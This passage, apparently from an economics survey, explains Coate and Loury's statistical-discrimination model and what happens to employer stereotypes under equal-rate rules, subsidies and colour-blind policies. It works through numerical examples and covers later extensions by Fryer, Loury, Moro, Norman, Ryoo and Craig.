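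Fang and Moro find this condition "rather difficult to interpret". Coate and Loury work it out for two distributions of training costs, using φ(0), which measures how strongly the worst possible signal suggests that a worker has not trained. If costs are spread evenly from zero to twice the average, ρ falls everywhere when either φ(0) is below 2 or the largest possible incentive is below the average cost. If costs follow an exponential distribution, where many are low and a few are very high, the limit on φ(0) rises to about 8.4 and the other condition stays the same.

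They draw a rough rule of thumb from these cases. The equal-rate rule will end the stereotype if the signal reveals little about training, or if training is not worthwhile for the average worker even at the hiring standard that rewards it most. These conditions are undesirable in themselves, but they are sufficient rather than necessary, so the rule can also work where neither holds.

### A case in which the rule works

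The worked example from the previous section, in which r and ω are both 1, is one such case. The rule of thumb does not settle it, because the worst signal is conclusive evidence that a worker has not trained, and the largest incentive, 0.5, exactly equals the average cost. The shares can be calculated directly from

ρ(s) = (1 − s)² + 2s(1 − s)G(β(s))

| Standard | Share who train | Share who get the better job |
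|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 47% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 47% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 39% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The last column falls throughout. Training rises steeply as the standard goes from 0.1 to 0.4, but not by enough to offset the workers the higher standard excludes. By Proposition 2, employers must therefore end up with equal beliefs about the two groups.

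Suppose that employers initially believe that half of W workers and no B workers are qualified, and that B workers are a tiny minority. Half of W workers have the better job. Changing how they treat W workers would be expensive, so employers keep that the same and meet the rule by giving the better job to half of B workers too.

| Round | Belief about B | Standard for B | Share of B who then train |
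|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 50% |

In the first round, employers expect every B worker to be unqualified. Half of unqualified workers have signals above 0.29, so employers set the standard for B there to promote half the group. This raises the incentive to train from zero to 0.41, and 38 per cent of B workers train. Employers then raise the standard to keep promoting half the group, which increases the incentive further. Over successive rounds, their estimate of the qualified share of B workers rises from 0 to 0.38, 0.49 and 0.50.

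The government can then lift the rule without any loss. In this example, it could do so even after the first round, because a belief of 0.38 is well above the tipping point of 0.15, and employers and workers would complete the adjustment without the rule. The rule avoids the problem of the lone employer because it makes all employers change their standards at once.

At the start of this path, the employer is certain that no B worker is qualified, so it expects the same loss whichever B workers it promotes. The calculation depends on the assumption that it promotes those with the highest signals, as it would if it thought that even a few might be qualified. If it chose at random instead, B workers would gain nothing from training, and the employer would continue to believe that none were qualified.

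Proposition 2 also guarantees only that employers will hold equal beliefs about the two groups, and those beliefs can be equally low. Coate and Loury warn in a footnote that the rule might worsen employers' opinion of W instead of improving their opinion of B, leaving both groups worse off. This happens in the worked example if the two groups are the same size. For each W worker it promotes, an employer must promote one B worker, whom it believes to be unqualified. The employer gains at most 1 from even the most promising W worker and loses 1 on the B worker, so no such pair is profitable. It therefore complies by promoting nobody. W workers stop training, and the market reaches an equilibrium with no qualified workers in either group.

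### A case in which the rule fails

Coate and Loury's counterexample uses a test with three results (pass, unclear or fail), a kind of test that Kim and Loury later adopted. In a numerical version they suggest, 30 per cent of qualified workers and 20 per cent of unqualified workers get an unclear result, and r is 2/3, so a bad appointment costs an employer one and a half times what a good one earns. Suppose ω is 0.7 and W makes up 95 per cent of the population, both within the range they allow. Training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of a group that trains equals the incentive.

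Without the rule, employers have to decide only about unclear results. These are two-thirds as common among unqualified workers as among qualified ones, so φ is 2/3. The employer's condition, r ≥ [(1 − π)/π]φ, reduces to π ≥ 0.5, so employers give a group the benefit of the doubt if they believe at least half of it is qualified.

Both possible policies are self-confirming. If a group gets the benefit of the doubt, training raises a worker's chance of the better job from 20 to 100 per cent. The incentive to train is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and 56 per cent of the group trains. If the group does not get the benefit of the doubt, training raises the chance from zero to 70 per cent. The incentive is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and 49 per cent trains. In the discriminatory equilibrium, employers give the benefit of the doubt to W but not to B.

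| | B before the rule | W before and under the rule | B under the rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of the better job if qualified | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance if unqualified | 0% | 20% | 37% |
| Share qualified | 49% | 56% | 44% |
| Share who get the better job | 34% | 65% | 65% |
| Share of those promoted who are qualified | 100% | 86% | 68% |

When the government introduces the rule, employers have to close a gap of 31 percentage points. They start by giving the better job to B workers with unclear results, which raises B's rate to 59 per cent, compared with W's 65. To close the remaining 6 points, employers can promote some B workers who failed or turn away some W workers with unclear results.

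An employer loses x_u by promoting a B worker who failed the test. A W worker with an unclear result has a 66 per cent chance of being qualified, so the employer loses an average of only 0.094x_u by turning one away. But W is 19 times as large as B, so an employer has to turn away 19 W workers to narrow the gap as much as promoting one B worker would. Doing so would lose the employer about 1.8x_u, so employers promote B workers who failed and don't change how they treat W workers.

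Let α be the share of failing B workers whom employers promote. To match W's rate of 64.8 per cent, they need

π + (1 − π)(0.2 + 0.8α) = 0.648

which gives α = (0.56 − π)/(1 − π). With the initial belief of 0.49, employers promote about 14 per cent of the B workers who fail.

B workers now have less reason to train. A trained worker is certain of the better job, but an untrained one gets it with probability 0.2 + 0.8α. The incentive to train is therefore 0.56(1 − α), and substituting for α gives the next belief about B:

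π' = 0.56 × 0.44/(1 − π)

A belief is self-confirming if π' = π, which means that π(1 − π) = 0.2464, so π is either 0.56 or 0.44. At 0.56, employers treat the groups alike and promote no one who fails. At 0.44, they promote about 21 per cent of failing B workers. Coate and Loury call the second case a patronizing equilibrium, because employers expect less of B workers and make it easier for them to succeed, which gives them less reason to prove the employers wrong.

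Only 0.44 is stable. The formula lowers any belief between 0.44 and 0.56, where π(1 − π) is greater than 0.2464, and raises any belief below 0.44 towards it. Starting from 0.49, the belief falls to 0.483, 0.477 and 0.471, and reaches 0.447 after ten rounds. A belief that starts at 0.55, just short of equality, also falls towards 0.44. Employers who slightly underrate B promote a few failing workers to satisfy the rule, a few more B workers then decide not to train, and employers have to promote more failing workers.

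Proposition 3 generalizes this result. It assumes that more than half of a group trains when it gets the benefit of the doubt, that the discriminatory equilibrium exists, and that W makes up a large enough share of the population. Under those assumptions, the patronizing equilibrium is the only stable one. That equilibrium leaves B less qualified than before the rule if the two groups' original qualified shares add up to more than 100 per cent, as 49 and 56 per cent do.

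Proposition 2 does not apply to the example because ρ does not fall everywhere. If employers gave a group the benefit of the doubt and also promoted 10 per cent of those who failed, its qualified share would drop from 56 to 50.4 per cent. The share of the group with the better job would fall from 64.8 to 64.3 per cent, even though the standard was easier. It returns to 64.8 per cent only when employers promote 21 per cent of those who failed. Two different standards therefore produce the same hiring rate, and employers apply one to each group.

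B workers are still better off while the rule lasts, since it raises the chance of getting the better job for both trained and untrained workers. Fang and Moro observe that, with wages fixed, affirmative action can only benefit B workers. The rule fails in what employers learn from it. Before the rule, every B worker in the better job was qualified. Under the rule, almost a third are unqualified, compared with 14 per cent of W workers in that job. Critics of preferential policies predicted this poor performance, which appears here even though B workers started with the same abilities as W workers.

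Lifting the rule undoes all of B's gain. Employers believe 44 per cent of B is qualified, below the 50 per cent they require before giving workers the benefit of the doubt, so they go back to promoting only those who pass. The share of B in the better job drops from 65 to 31 per cent, lower than before the rule. The harder standard then makes training more worthwhile, and B returns to its original position, with 49 per cent qualified and 34 per cent in the better job. The government would have to keep the rule permanently to preserve the gain.

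The argument holds only for a narrow range of payoffs. With the same test, the same r and W workers making up 95 per cent of the population, ω must be between about 0.667 and 0.714. If ω is higher, more than half of B workers would train even without the benefit of the doubt, so there would be no stereotype. If it is lower, employers would rather comply by turning away some W workers with unclear results, and Coate and Loury's reasoning no longer applies. The range widens somewhat if B is a smaller group, but the example is still better evidence that the rule can fail than that it is likely to fail.

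A less demanding rule would have worked in this market. Suppose the government requires employers to give the better job to half of B workers. Employers then promote everyone in B who passes and 63 per cent of those with unclear results. This raises the incentive to train, and 53 per cent of B workers become qualified. Employers are now willing to promote every B worker with an unclear result. In the next round, 56 per cent of B workers train, and B reaches the same hiring rate as W without employers promoting anyone who failed. A rule requiring full equality fails here because employers must meet it before more B workers have had a chance to train.

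In *Antidiscrimination Enforcement and the Problem of Patronization* (1993), Coate and Loury examined a similar market in which employers are also prejudiced against the minority. According to Fang and Moro's summary, gradually rising targets may be more likely to end the disparity than requiring proportional representation immediately.

### Why patronizing equilibria depend on group size

The three-result test is unusual in that many different signals carry the same information, and a pass or a fail is conclusive. Coate and Loury therefore show that patronizing equilibria can also arise with smooth distributions of signals and costs. To do so, they rewrite the employer's problem using a shadow price, γ, which measures how much profit the employer would gain if the government relaxed the equality requirement slightly. The employer sets standards for B and W as it would without the rule, except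 that it replaces the payoff ratio r with

r_b = [x_q + γ/(1 − λ)] / [x_u − γ/(1 − λ)] for B

r_w = [x_q − γ/λ] / [x_u + γ/λ] for W

Employers behave as if they received a subsidy of γ/(1 − λ) for each B worker in the better job and paid a tax of γ/λ for each W worker there. They therefore lower the standard for B workers and raise it for W workers.

In the worked example, B is 10 per cent of the population. In the first round, employers are certain that no B worker is qualified. The implied subsidy for promoting a B worker is 1, which covers the whole expected loss, and the implied tax on a W worker is 0.11. The standard for B falls from 1 to 0.33, the standard for W rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and employers give the better job to 44 per cent of each group. After two rounds of adjustment, about 50 per cent of each group is qualified.

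The subsidy and the tax differ because the groups differ in size. To narrow the gap in promotion rates by ten percentage points, a firm with 950 W workers and 50 B workers can promote either five more B workers or 95 fewer W workers. The implied subsidy per B worker is therefore 19 times the implied tax per W worker. When group B is small, employers make almost the whole adjustment by lowering B's standard, and they can lower it well past the point where easier standards stop encouraging people to train.

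Proposition 4 assumes that the distributions are smooth, that the likelihood ratio φ strictly falls as the signal improves, and that training is never free. Under these assumptions, if ρ rises anywhere on the easy side of the peak, a patronizing equilibrium exists for some values of λ, ω and r. The equilibrium still exists after small changes in any of these values, or after any increase in W's share of the population.

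The proof starts from a standard at which ρ is rising, with payoffs chosen so that this standard is self-confirming for both groups. As γ rises from zero, the standard for B falls and the standard for W rises. Because ρ is rising at the starting point, employers at first hire a smaller share of B than of W, even though B faces the easier standard. As the subsidy approaches the full cost of a bad hire, employers become willing to hire everyone in B, and B's hiring rate approaches 100 per cent. If B is small, the standard for W hardly moves over this range. B's rate therefore starts below W's and ends above it, so the two are equal at some value of γ. At that value, employers satisfy the rule with an easier standard for B, fewer B workers train, and employers correctly believe that the group is less qualified.

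This shows that the equilibrium exists, but not that a market with an existing stereotype would move towards it, as one does in the three-result example. Coate and Loury also accept that a patronizing equilibrium might do lasting good, because the rule could raise the qualified share of group B far enough that employers' beliefs about the two groups would converge after the rule ended. But a regulator could not rely on this, and might perpetuate the different treatment of the groups that it wanted to stop.

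Not every model of self-fulfilling discrimination has this problem. In the model from *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022), a quota leaves only the impartial equilibria that existed without it, provided the parameters meet a certain condition.

### When training costs differ between the groups

So far B and W have had the same training costs, and employers' beliefs have been the only obstacle. Coate and Loury also consider a case in which B's members face higher costs, perhaps because they had worse schools. Employers have no stereotype here, because they already hold the best self-confirming belief available about each group. Fewer of B's members are qualified because training costs them more. The government then introduces a modest preference that requires employers to narrow the gap in hiring rates but not close it.

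The effect depends on how demanding employers' initial standards are. If both groups face standards below the level at which workers train most, raising W's standard a little makes W workers train more, and lowering B's makes B workers train less. The hiring gap then narrows while the skill gap widens. This can happen even if ρ is decreasing everywhere for both groups, a condition that would rule out patronizing equilibria if the two groups had the same training costs.

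An invented example uses the same signals as the worked example, with ω = 1 and r = 3, so a good appointment earns three times what a bad one loses. Training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for W and between 0 and 1.25 for B. B is small enough that employers leave W's standard unchanged. The preference requires employers to halve the gap in hiring rates.

| | W | B before the preference | B under the preference |
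|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Share qualified | 43% | 37% | 34% |
| Share who get the better job | 66% | 58% | 62% |

The preference reduces the hiring gap from 8 percentage points to 4, but the skill gap grows from 6 points to 8. In this example, training rewards workers most at a standard of 0.5, and B's standard was already below that before the preference lowered it.

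If both groups had started with standards above 0.5, the same kind of preference would have narrowed both gaps. B workers would have trained more as their standard fell towards the peak, and if employers had also raised W's standard, W workers would have trained less. A regulator who sees only the hiring rates cannot tell which of these two situations a labour market is in.

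## Comparing colour-blind rules and subsidies

To enforce the equal-rate rule, a regulator needs to know only who got the better job. Coate and Loury discuss four other ways to end a stereotype, two of which would require the regulator to know more.

| Policy | What the regulator must see | What the policy changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for all | Every worker's signal | Employers can no longer set separate standards | Outsiders rarely see the signals |
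| Payment to employers for each B worker in the better job | Who gets the better job | Employers' curve for B moves down | A large payment makes B's standard too easy |
| Payment to B workers who get the better job | Who gets the better job | Workers' curve for B moves up | It has no effect if employers promote nobody in B |
| Payment to B workers who train | Who has trained | Workers' curve for B moves up | Effort is hard to observe |

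### One standard for everyone

The simplest remedy is a colour-blind rule, which requires employers to treat B and W workers alike if they have the same signal. Both groups then have the same reason to train, so they become equally qualified and employers stop believing that one group is less qualified.

Under this rule, employers set a single standard based on their average belief about all workers. In the pass/unclear/fail example from the previous section, 56 per cent of W and 49 per cent of B are qualified, and W makes up 95 per cent of the population. The average is just under 56 per cent, above the 50 per cent employers require before they promote workers with unclear results. They therefore promote all such workers, and B's qualified share rises to 56 per cent. The rule makes beliefs equal but does not guarantee that they are high. If B made up more than 86 per cent of the population,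 the average would be below 50 per cent, and employers would no longer promote W workers with unclear results either.

Coate and Loury set the colour-blind rule aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer relied on in every decision. They give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. In their model, outsiders can see who got which job but not the signals the employer used.

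A regulator might try to enforce the rule by checking how many minority workers each firm hires. Fryer and Loury (2005), in *Affirmative Action and Its Mythology*, explain why this tends to turn a ban on discrimination into something like a quota. An auditor who sees that a firm hired few minority workers cannot tell whether it rejected qualified applicants or received few. The second possibility is common in small firms. If half of all minority applicants are qualified and a firm receives ten, there is a 17 per cent chance that three or fewer are qualified. A fair employer in that position has a reason to hire more minority workers than it otherwise would, to avoid an undeserved penalty. Fryer and Loury call the resulting target an "implicit quota".

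The obstacle may be smaller when a computer makes the assessment. Zhu (2023), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, points out that a regulator can check a machine's estimates in a way that it cannot check a manager's beliefs, although deleting group labels from the training data does not help if other variables reveal the group.

### Paying employers or paying workers

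The government could instead pay employers for each B worker they put in the better job, or pay a bonus to B workers who get it. The choice of recipient matters in this model because equal-pay laws fix the wage for each job, and Coate and Loury assume that employers and workers cannot make side deals to share the money. In an ordinary market it would not matter, because the price would adjust.

A payment of σ to employers changes their payoff ratio for B workers from r to

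r_b = (x_q + σ) / (x_u − σ)

This ratio is higher, so employers set a lower standard for B at any given belief. A bonus of τ to workers changes their incentive to train to

(ω + τ)[F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

so more B workers train at any given standard. Neither payment affects W.

An invented example shows how the size of the payment matters. It uses the signals from the original worked example, with ω = 1, x_u = 1 and x_q = 1.5. In both groups, 12 per cent of workers have training costs between 0 and 0.3, 33 per cent between 0.3 and 0.4, and 5 per cent between 0.4 and 0.5, spread evenly within each range. The other 50 per cent can never train. Without a payment, employers hold W to a standard of 0.41 and B to a standard of 0.87, and 49.2 per cent of W and 9 per cent of B are qualified. Employers' beliefs about both groups are stable, and the tipping point between them is a belief that 13.3 per cent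 of a group is qualified.

| Payment per B worker in the better job | Share of B qualified if employers receive it | Share of B qualified if workers receive it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| 0.10 | 48.4% | 50.0% |
| 0.99 | 5.1% | 50.0% |

Small payments of either kind raise the share of B workers who are qualified. The standard employers set for B workers is above the level at which workers train most, so when employers lower it, more B workers train, and employers respond by lowering it further. But a payment of 0.05 leaves B's qualified share below the tipping point, and the share falls back to 9 per cent when the payment ends. Coate and Loury show that this is true of small subsidies in general.

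A payment of 0.10 takes B past the tipping point whichever side receives it. At 0.99 the two policies have opposite effects. Employers who receive that much lose almost nothing on an unqualified B worker, so they lower B's standard to 0.07. At that standard 87 per cent of untrained workers get the better job, and B ends up less qualified than it was without the subsidy. (At some payments between 0.10 and 0.99, B's share keeps swinging up and down without settling.)

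A bonus to workers avoids this drawback because it makes training more worthwhile at every standard. Employers also ease B's standard under a bonus, but only after more B workers have trained. Under the two larger bonuses, employers come to think slightly better of B than of W. Coate and Loury suggest that the government could then phase out the bonus, and employers would settle on the same belief about both groups. This is why they generally prefer paying workers.

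Coate and Loury also make the stronger claim that no subsidy to employers can eliminate the stereotype if W's standard is already below the level at which workers train most. A subsidized employer that thought equally well of both groups would set a lower standard for B than for W, which would lead fewer B workers to train. In the example, the share of B workers who train therefore stays below W's 49.2 per cent under the employer subsidy. However, the claim holds only while the government pays the subsidy. If the government ends the 0.10 subsidy once B has reached 48.4 per cent, B is far above the tipping point, and the model's adjustment process then raises B's share to 49.2 per cent.

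### Subsidies where the equal-rate rule failed

In the pass/unclear/fail example, the equal-rate rule reduces B's qualified share from 49 to 44 per cent, while a small subsidy to either side raises it to 56 per cent.

Before any policy, employers promote only the B workers who pass. A B worker with an unclear result has a 59 per cent chance of being qualified. Promoting that worker brings an employer an average of

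0.590 × (2/3)x_u − 0.410x_u = −0.016x_u

Any payment above about 1.6 per cent of x_u, the loss from an unqualified worker, makes this worthwhile. Employers then promote B workers with unclear results, which raises B workers' incentive to train from 0.49 to 0.56, and 56 per cent of them train. Because this share is above 50 per cent, employers continue to do so after the subsidy ends.

A bonus leads to the same outcome by giving workers more reason to train. While employers promote only those who pass, training raises a worker's chance of getting the better job by 70 percentage points. More than half of B will train if 0.7 × (ω + τ) is above 0.5, so the bonus must raise the value of the job from 0.70 to just above 0.714. Employers then start promoting workers with unclear results, and the government can withdraw the bonus. If the government could see who had trained, paying each trained B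 worker slightly more than 0.01 would also be enough.

The employer subsidy avoids the problem that Coate and Loury warned about because W's standard in this market is the one that encourages the most training, and B workers who face the same standard train as much as W workers do. B's standard would become too easy only if employers promoted workers who fail the test. Employers know that these workers are unqualified, so they will refuse to promote them unless the subsidy covers the whole of x_u. Any subsidy between about 1.6 and 100 per cent of x_u therefore leads B workers to train as much as W workers. The equal-rate rule did worse because it led employers to promote B workers who had failed the test.

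The required payments are small because B starts only one percentage point below the 50 per cent that employers require. At the lowest value of ω for which Coate and Loury's example works, the payment to employers rises to about 5 per cent of x_u and the bonus to about 7 per cent of ω. A group further from its tipping point could need much larger payments. The government also has to pay for every B worker in the better job, including those whom employers would have promoted anyway.

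### When employers promote nobody in the group

Neither subsidy works if employers believe that no B worker is qualified and promote none of them. A bonus of any size for getting the better job is worth nothing to workers who have no chance of getting that job. An employer subsidy below x_u does not cover the certain loss on each B worker, so employers still promote none of them. If the subsidy is above x_u, employers gain from promoting every B worker, trained or not, so B workers still have no reason to train.

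Coate and Loury conclude that in this case an equal-rate rule seems to be the only way to make progress. Unlike a subsidy, the rule requires employers to promote some B workers without making it profitable to promote all of them. In the original worked example, where group B is tiny, this ended the stereotype, provided that employers chose the B workers with the highest signals.

A direct payment for training would also work, because workers would receive it whether or not they expected a promotion. In the original worked example, the lowest training cost is 0.15. If the government pays 0.16 to each B worker who trains, B's qualified share rises from zero to 1.4, then 5.5, then 16 per cent. The government can then stop paying, because the share has passed the tipping point of 15 per cent and will continue to rise to 50 per cent.

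Coate and Loury rule this policy out because they have in mind investments such as studying hard at school, which neither employers nor the government can easily monitor. They note that if the government could observe these investments, it might do well to subsidize training in both groups, because workers do not consider how their own training helps the rest of their group.

Craig and Fryer (2018), in *Complementary Bias*, propose "investment insurance" for a government that can at least partly observe workers' signals. The government offers to hire any worker who appears qualified but whom employers have rejected. In the simplest case, it sees the same signal as employers and promises a job worth ω to every rejected B worker with a signal of at least 0.5. In the original worked example, half of B workers would then train. Employers would notice and start to promote those workers themselves,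 so the government would have nobody left to hire.

In Craig and Fryer's model, firms as well as workers must invest, for example in flexible hours, before a group can do well at the firm. Workers may then decide not to train because they expect a hostile workplace, even if employers think well of them. Every policy that Coate and Loury analysed can do harm in this model, because none addresses the expectations of both workers and employers. A bonus for workers is therefore a safer choice only if employers' beliefs are the main obstacle.

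### Helping people before or after they acquire skills

Coate and Loury's analysis suggests that subsidising training is attractive wherever a government can observe that training. Fryer and Loury (2013), in *Valuing Diversity*, study a different problem and reach a different conclusion. In their model, B workers have higher training costs on average, and the government wants to raise their share of a fixed number of positions with as little loss of total output as possible. It can help people before or after they acquire skills, and it can take account of group membership or ignore it.

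| | Before people acquire skills | After people acquire skills |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware | Scholarships for minority students | Reserved jobs or separate admission standards |
| Colour-blind | Subsidies for everyone for the kinds of training that help B most | Guaranteed university places for the top students of every high school |

If the government can use group membership when it allocates positions, the cheapest policy is to subsidize positions for B workers but not their training. In the model, people learn how productive they are and then bid for positions in a competitive market. A subsidy that makes positions cheaper for B workers also makes training more valuable to them, because they are more likely to be able to use their skills. Fryer and Loury prove that this raises the incentive to train by exactly the right amount. An additional training subsidy would persuade some people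 to train even though their costs exceed the benefit.

This result does not contradict Coate and Loury's case for training subsidies, because Fryer and Loury's model contains no stereotypes. A B worker who trains does not change how anyone treats other B workers, so training has no unrewarded benefit for the government to pay for. The policy also has no natural end date, since B's higher training costs remain. Because the number of positions is fixed, every additional position for B is one fewer for W, whereas in Coate and Loury's model B can gain without any loss to W.

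The best time to intervene also depends on facts that these models take as given. In their 2005 paper, Fryer and Loury consider a university system that wants more minority professors. It could admit more minority students to graduate school, which would develop their skills, but some would drop out. Or it could lower the standard for hiring new professors, which would direct help to particular people but risk more serious mistakes. They call the choice an open empirical question.

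### Ignoring group membership while raising a group's share

Coate and Loury's colour-blind rule is meant to ensure equal treatment. Fryer and Loury use "colour-blind affirmative action" for policies that also ignore group membership, but that governments or colleges choose in order to increase a group's share. One example is the guaranteed college places for top high-school students in Texas, Florida and California. High schools differ in their racial make-up, so admitting the best students from each one produces a more diverse intake.

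Under a technical condition on how skill affects productivity, the cheapest colour-blind way to allocate positions in the 2013 model is to give some away by lottery and sell the rest at a higher price than before. A lottery favours B because B workers are under-represented among the highest bidders. But it also gives positions to less productive people and changes everyone's reward for training. The government may then need to subsidize training for all, or even tax it. It should subsidize training if B's share of the people who are undecided about training is larger than its share of those who can only just afford a position. For example, a subsidy would be right if B made up 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, and a tax would be right if the figures were reversed.

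Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, estimated what colleges lose by using colour-blind methods. A college that cannot use race but wants to admit more black students does best to rank applicants by

predicted performance + θ × predicted probability of being black

where a higher θ means a stronger preference. The college calculates both predictions from other information, such as test scores and neighbourhood. It therefore gives extra weight to traits that are more common among black applicants, even if they say little about how well a student will do.

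Fryer and colleagues used records of students who entered seven selective American colleges in 1989 to simulate a college that could keep only half of its students but had to keep the same proportion of black students. They scored each policy by the average class rank it predicted for the students who stayed, setting the score for a policy with no preference at 100. Colour-blind selection scored lower than group-aware selection at every college, by less than one point at one and by more than 6.6 at another. At most of the colleges, the loss was similar to the loss from ignoring test scores or school grades. These figures are rough because the data cover only students who were admitted and enrolled. The true losses could be larger or smaller, and the researchers say they have no convincing way to correct for this.

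They also built a model in which students decide how hard to work before they apply. In it, colour-blind preferences weaken the link between effort and admission for every applicant, including those the college does not mean to help. As the college's target approaches equal admission rates, the share of students who choose to work hard falls towards zero. With group-aware preferences, the college can reach equal rates without destroying the incentive to work.

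## Checking which assumptions the results depend on

Coate and Loury's results on self-confirming stereotypes and patronizing equilibria come from a model with fixed wages, simple contracts, random matching and employers whose only role is to assign workers to jobs. Other economists have replaced these assumptions one at a time. Some form of discrimination still occurs under most of these changes, but the effects of the equal-rate rule vary widely.

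### Wages that respond to supply

In the Coate–Loury model, a qualified worker in the better job is worth the same to an employer no matter how many other qualified workers there are. Fang and Moro note that letting firms compete on wages changes little as long as this remains true. The results change when firms need workers in both kinds of job, because a qualified worker then adds less to output when qualified workers are plentiful. Moro and Norman (2003) analysed such a model, in which competition makes each worker's wage equal to what firms expect that worker to add.

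An invented example shows how one group can gain from discrimination against the other. Each group has 100 workers, and total output is 2√(C × S), where C is the number of qualified workers in the better job and S is the number of workers in the ordinary job. Eighty per cent of qualified workers and 20 per cent of unqualified workers do well on a test. In both groups, 5 per cent of workers can train for free, and the others' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.31.

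This market has only one equilibrium in which employers treat the groups alike. It also has a discriminatory equilibrium, in which employers give the better job to W workers who do well on the test and to no B workers.

| | Either group under equal treatment | W under discrimination | B under discrimination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share qualified | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| Average wage | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.52 |

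Employers have no reason to change this arrangement, because a B worker who does well on the test has only a 17 per cent chance of being qualified and would, on average, add less to output in the better job (0.34) than in the ordinary one (0.52).

B workers cannot escape this equilibrium by training as much as W workers do, because if half of each group were qualified, both jobs would pay 0.89 and nobody would have a reason to train. In the original model, B could move to the better equilibrium without any loss to W, but here W workers earn more because B workers do the ordinary work and do not compete for the better job. Moro and Norman describe this as one group exploiting the other as "cheap labor".

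The results also depend on group size. As firms confine more people to the ordinary job, a qualified worker becomes more valuable in the better one, until firms would profit from promoting some members of the excluded group. Fang and Moro suggest this may explain why South Africa's white minority relied on apartheid laws to keep the black majority in low-paid work. The smaller group also has more to gain from such laws when the excluded group is large.

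Moro and Norman (1999), in *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy*, found that when firms compete for workers, an employment quota can fail, as it can in Coate and Loury's model, and can also reduce the pay of the workers it is meant to help. Under the quota, competition sets the wage of B workers in the ordinary job equal to that of the least promising B worker in the better job. If the two wages differed, a rival firm could profit by attracting the cheaper of two almost identical workers. Because the quota makes firms promote B workers with weak signals, that wage is low, and B workers in the ordinary job earn less than they produce, while W workers in the same job earn more than they produce.

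The quota directly gives B workers more reason to train, because a good signal now raises their pay by more. But the group ends up worse off unless enough of them respond by training. This could not happen if wages were fixed. Fang and Moro say that combining a quota with equal average pay for the two groups in each job would lead to equal outcomes in this simple model, though they doubt it would be easy to apply in a more complicated economy.

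Hiring preferences for a group in one part of an economy can also lower that group's wages in another. Fang and Moro describe a model by Fang and Norman, motivated by Malaysia's decision in 1970 to reserve well-paid public jobs for Malays. Malays made little progress relative to the Chinese minority afterwards. In the model, public jobs pay skilled and unskilled workers equally, so the favoured group trains less and private employers lower their estimate of every member's skill. The excluded group can end up better off if the public wage is not too high and private employers' information is poor enough.

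Groups can also affect each other outside the workplace. In a model by Chaudhuri and Sethi, which Fang and Moro also describe, training is easier for people with skilled friends and neighbours. When the groups live apart, they can settle at different equilibria. Integration makes training easier for the less skilled group and harder for the other. Under some conditions, the stereotype cannot persist once the groups are integrated enough, even without any rule about hiring.

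### Bonds and the amount of training

Ryoo (1995), in *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch*, challenges the stereotype result more directly by considering contracts in which a worker posts a bond, a sum of money that the employer keeps if the worker turns out to be unqualified. Such contracts can eliminate the discriminatory equilibria.

In the original worked example, the better job is worth 1 to a worker, and training costs between 0.15 and 0.85. If employers offer the better job to anyone who posts a bond slightly larger than 1, only trained workers will accept, because they expect to get the bond back. Untrained workers would lose more than the job is worth. Training then guarantees a job worth more than the training costs, so everyone in both groups trains, and employers no longer need to consider a worker's test result or group.

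An employer could adopt the bond without waiting for others. An employer that requires a bond attracts no untrained workers, so it avoids the losses it would make on untrained B workers if it lowered its standard for them instead. It also profits from using the bond with W workers, because the test sometimes misjudges them. Once more than 15 per cent of employers require bonds, the B workers with the lowest training costs will start to train.

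The practical limits on contracts are a better reply to this objection than equal-pay laws, which would rule out a bond for B workers alone but not one that applies to everyone. Many workers could not afford a bond as large as the value of the job. An employer could also keep the money by falsely calling a good worker unqualified, and a court would struggle to check a claim about work habits. Ryoo faces a similar difficulty when workers cannot observe their own output, and assumes that the threat of legal liability keeps firms honest. The objection is therefore strongest for skills that an outsider can verify after hiring, and weaker for the life skills that Coate and Loury had in mind.

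Ryoo's own model avoids the problem by assuming that workers do not know their own ability, so they cannot tell whether they would lose a bond. Employers initially underestimate B workers' innate ability and set them a higher standard. Workers choose how much effort to put into acquiring skills, and skill is worth more in the harder job. A lower standard makes a worker more likely to get that job, so it encourages effort, whereas in a patronizing equilibrium a lower standard discourages it.

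An equal-rate rule has a different drawback in this model, which is that it places some B workers in jobs that are too hard for them and some W workers in jobs that are too easy. A promoted B worker cannot tell whether the rule is why he was promoted, so he may accept a job in which he will do badly. If training costs differ greatly between the groups, the gains from extra effort may not outweigh the harm from these mismatches.

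The patronizing result seems to depend on workers choosing only whether to train, not how much. Craig and Fryer cite a result by Altonji and Blank (1999) that patronizing equilibria disappear if workers can choose any amount of training. The patronizing result is therefore harder to apply to investments such as years of study than to a qualification that a person either has or lacks.

### Employers that also invest

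In Coate and Loury's model, employers decide who gets the better job but do nothing to make the workplace suit either group. In Craig and Fryer's model, firms can also invest in adapting the workplace to a group. Workers see a noisy signal of whether a firm has done this for their group, then decide whether to apply. Pessimism among either workers or firms can then keep group B's training low.

Craig and Fryer illustrate this with American history. Suppose employers had begun judging black and white workers alike after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In the usual models, black workers' prospects would improve immediately. But if black workers still expected hostile treatment, they might not train or apply, and employers would think less of them again.

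In Craig and Fryer's numerical example, the two groups are the same size, and workers' and firms' investment costs are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. A worker gains 3 from a job at a firm that has invested and loses 1 at a firm that has not. A firm gains 6 from a qualified worker and loses 2 on an unqualified one. The market has two stable equilibria, one where all workers and firms invest and one where none do. A tipping point lies between them, where a third of workers and a third of firms invest.

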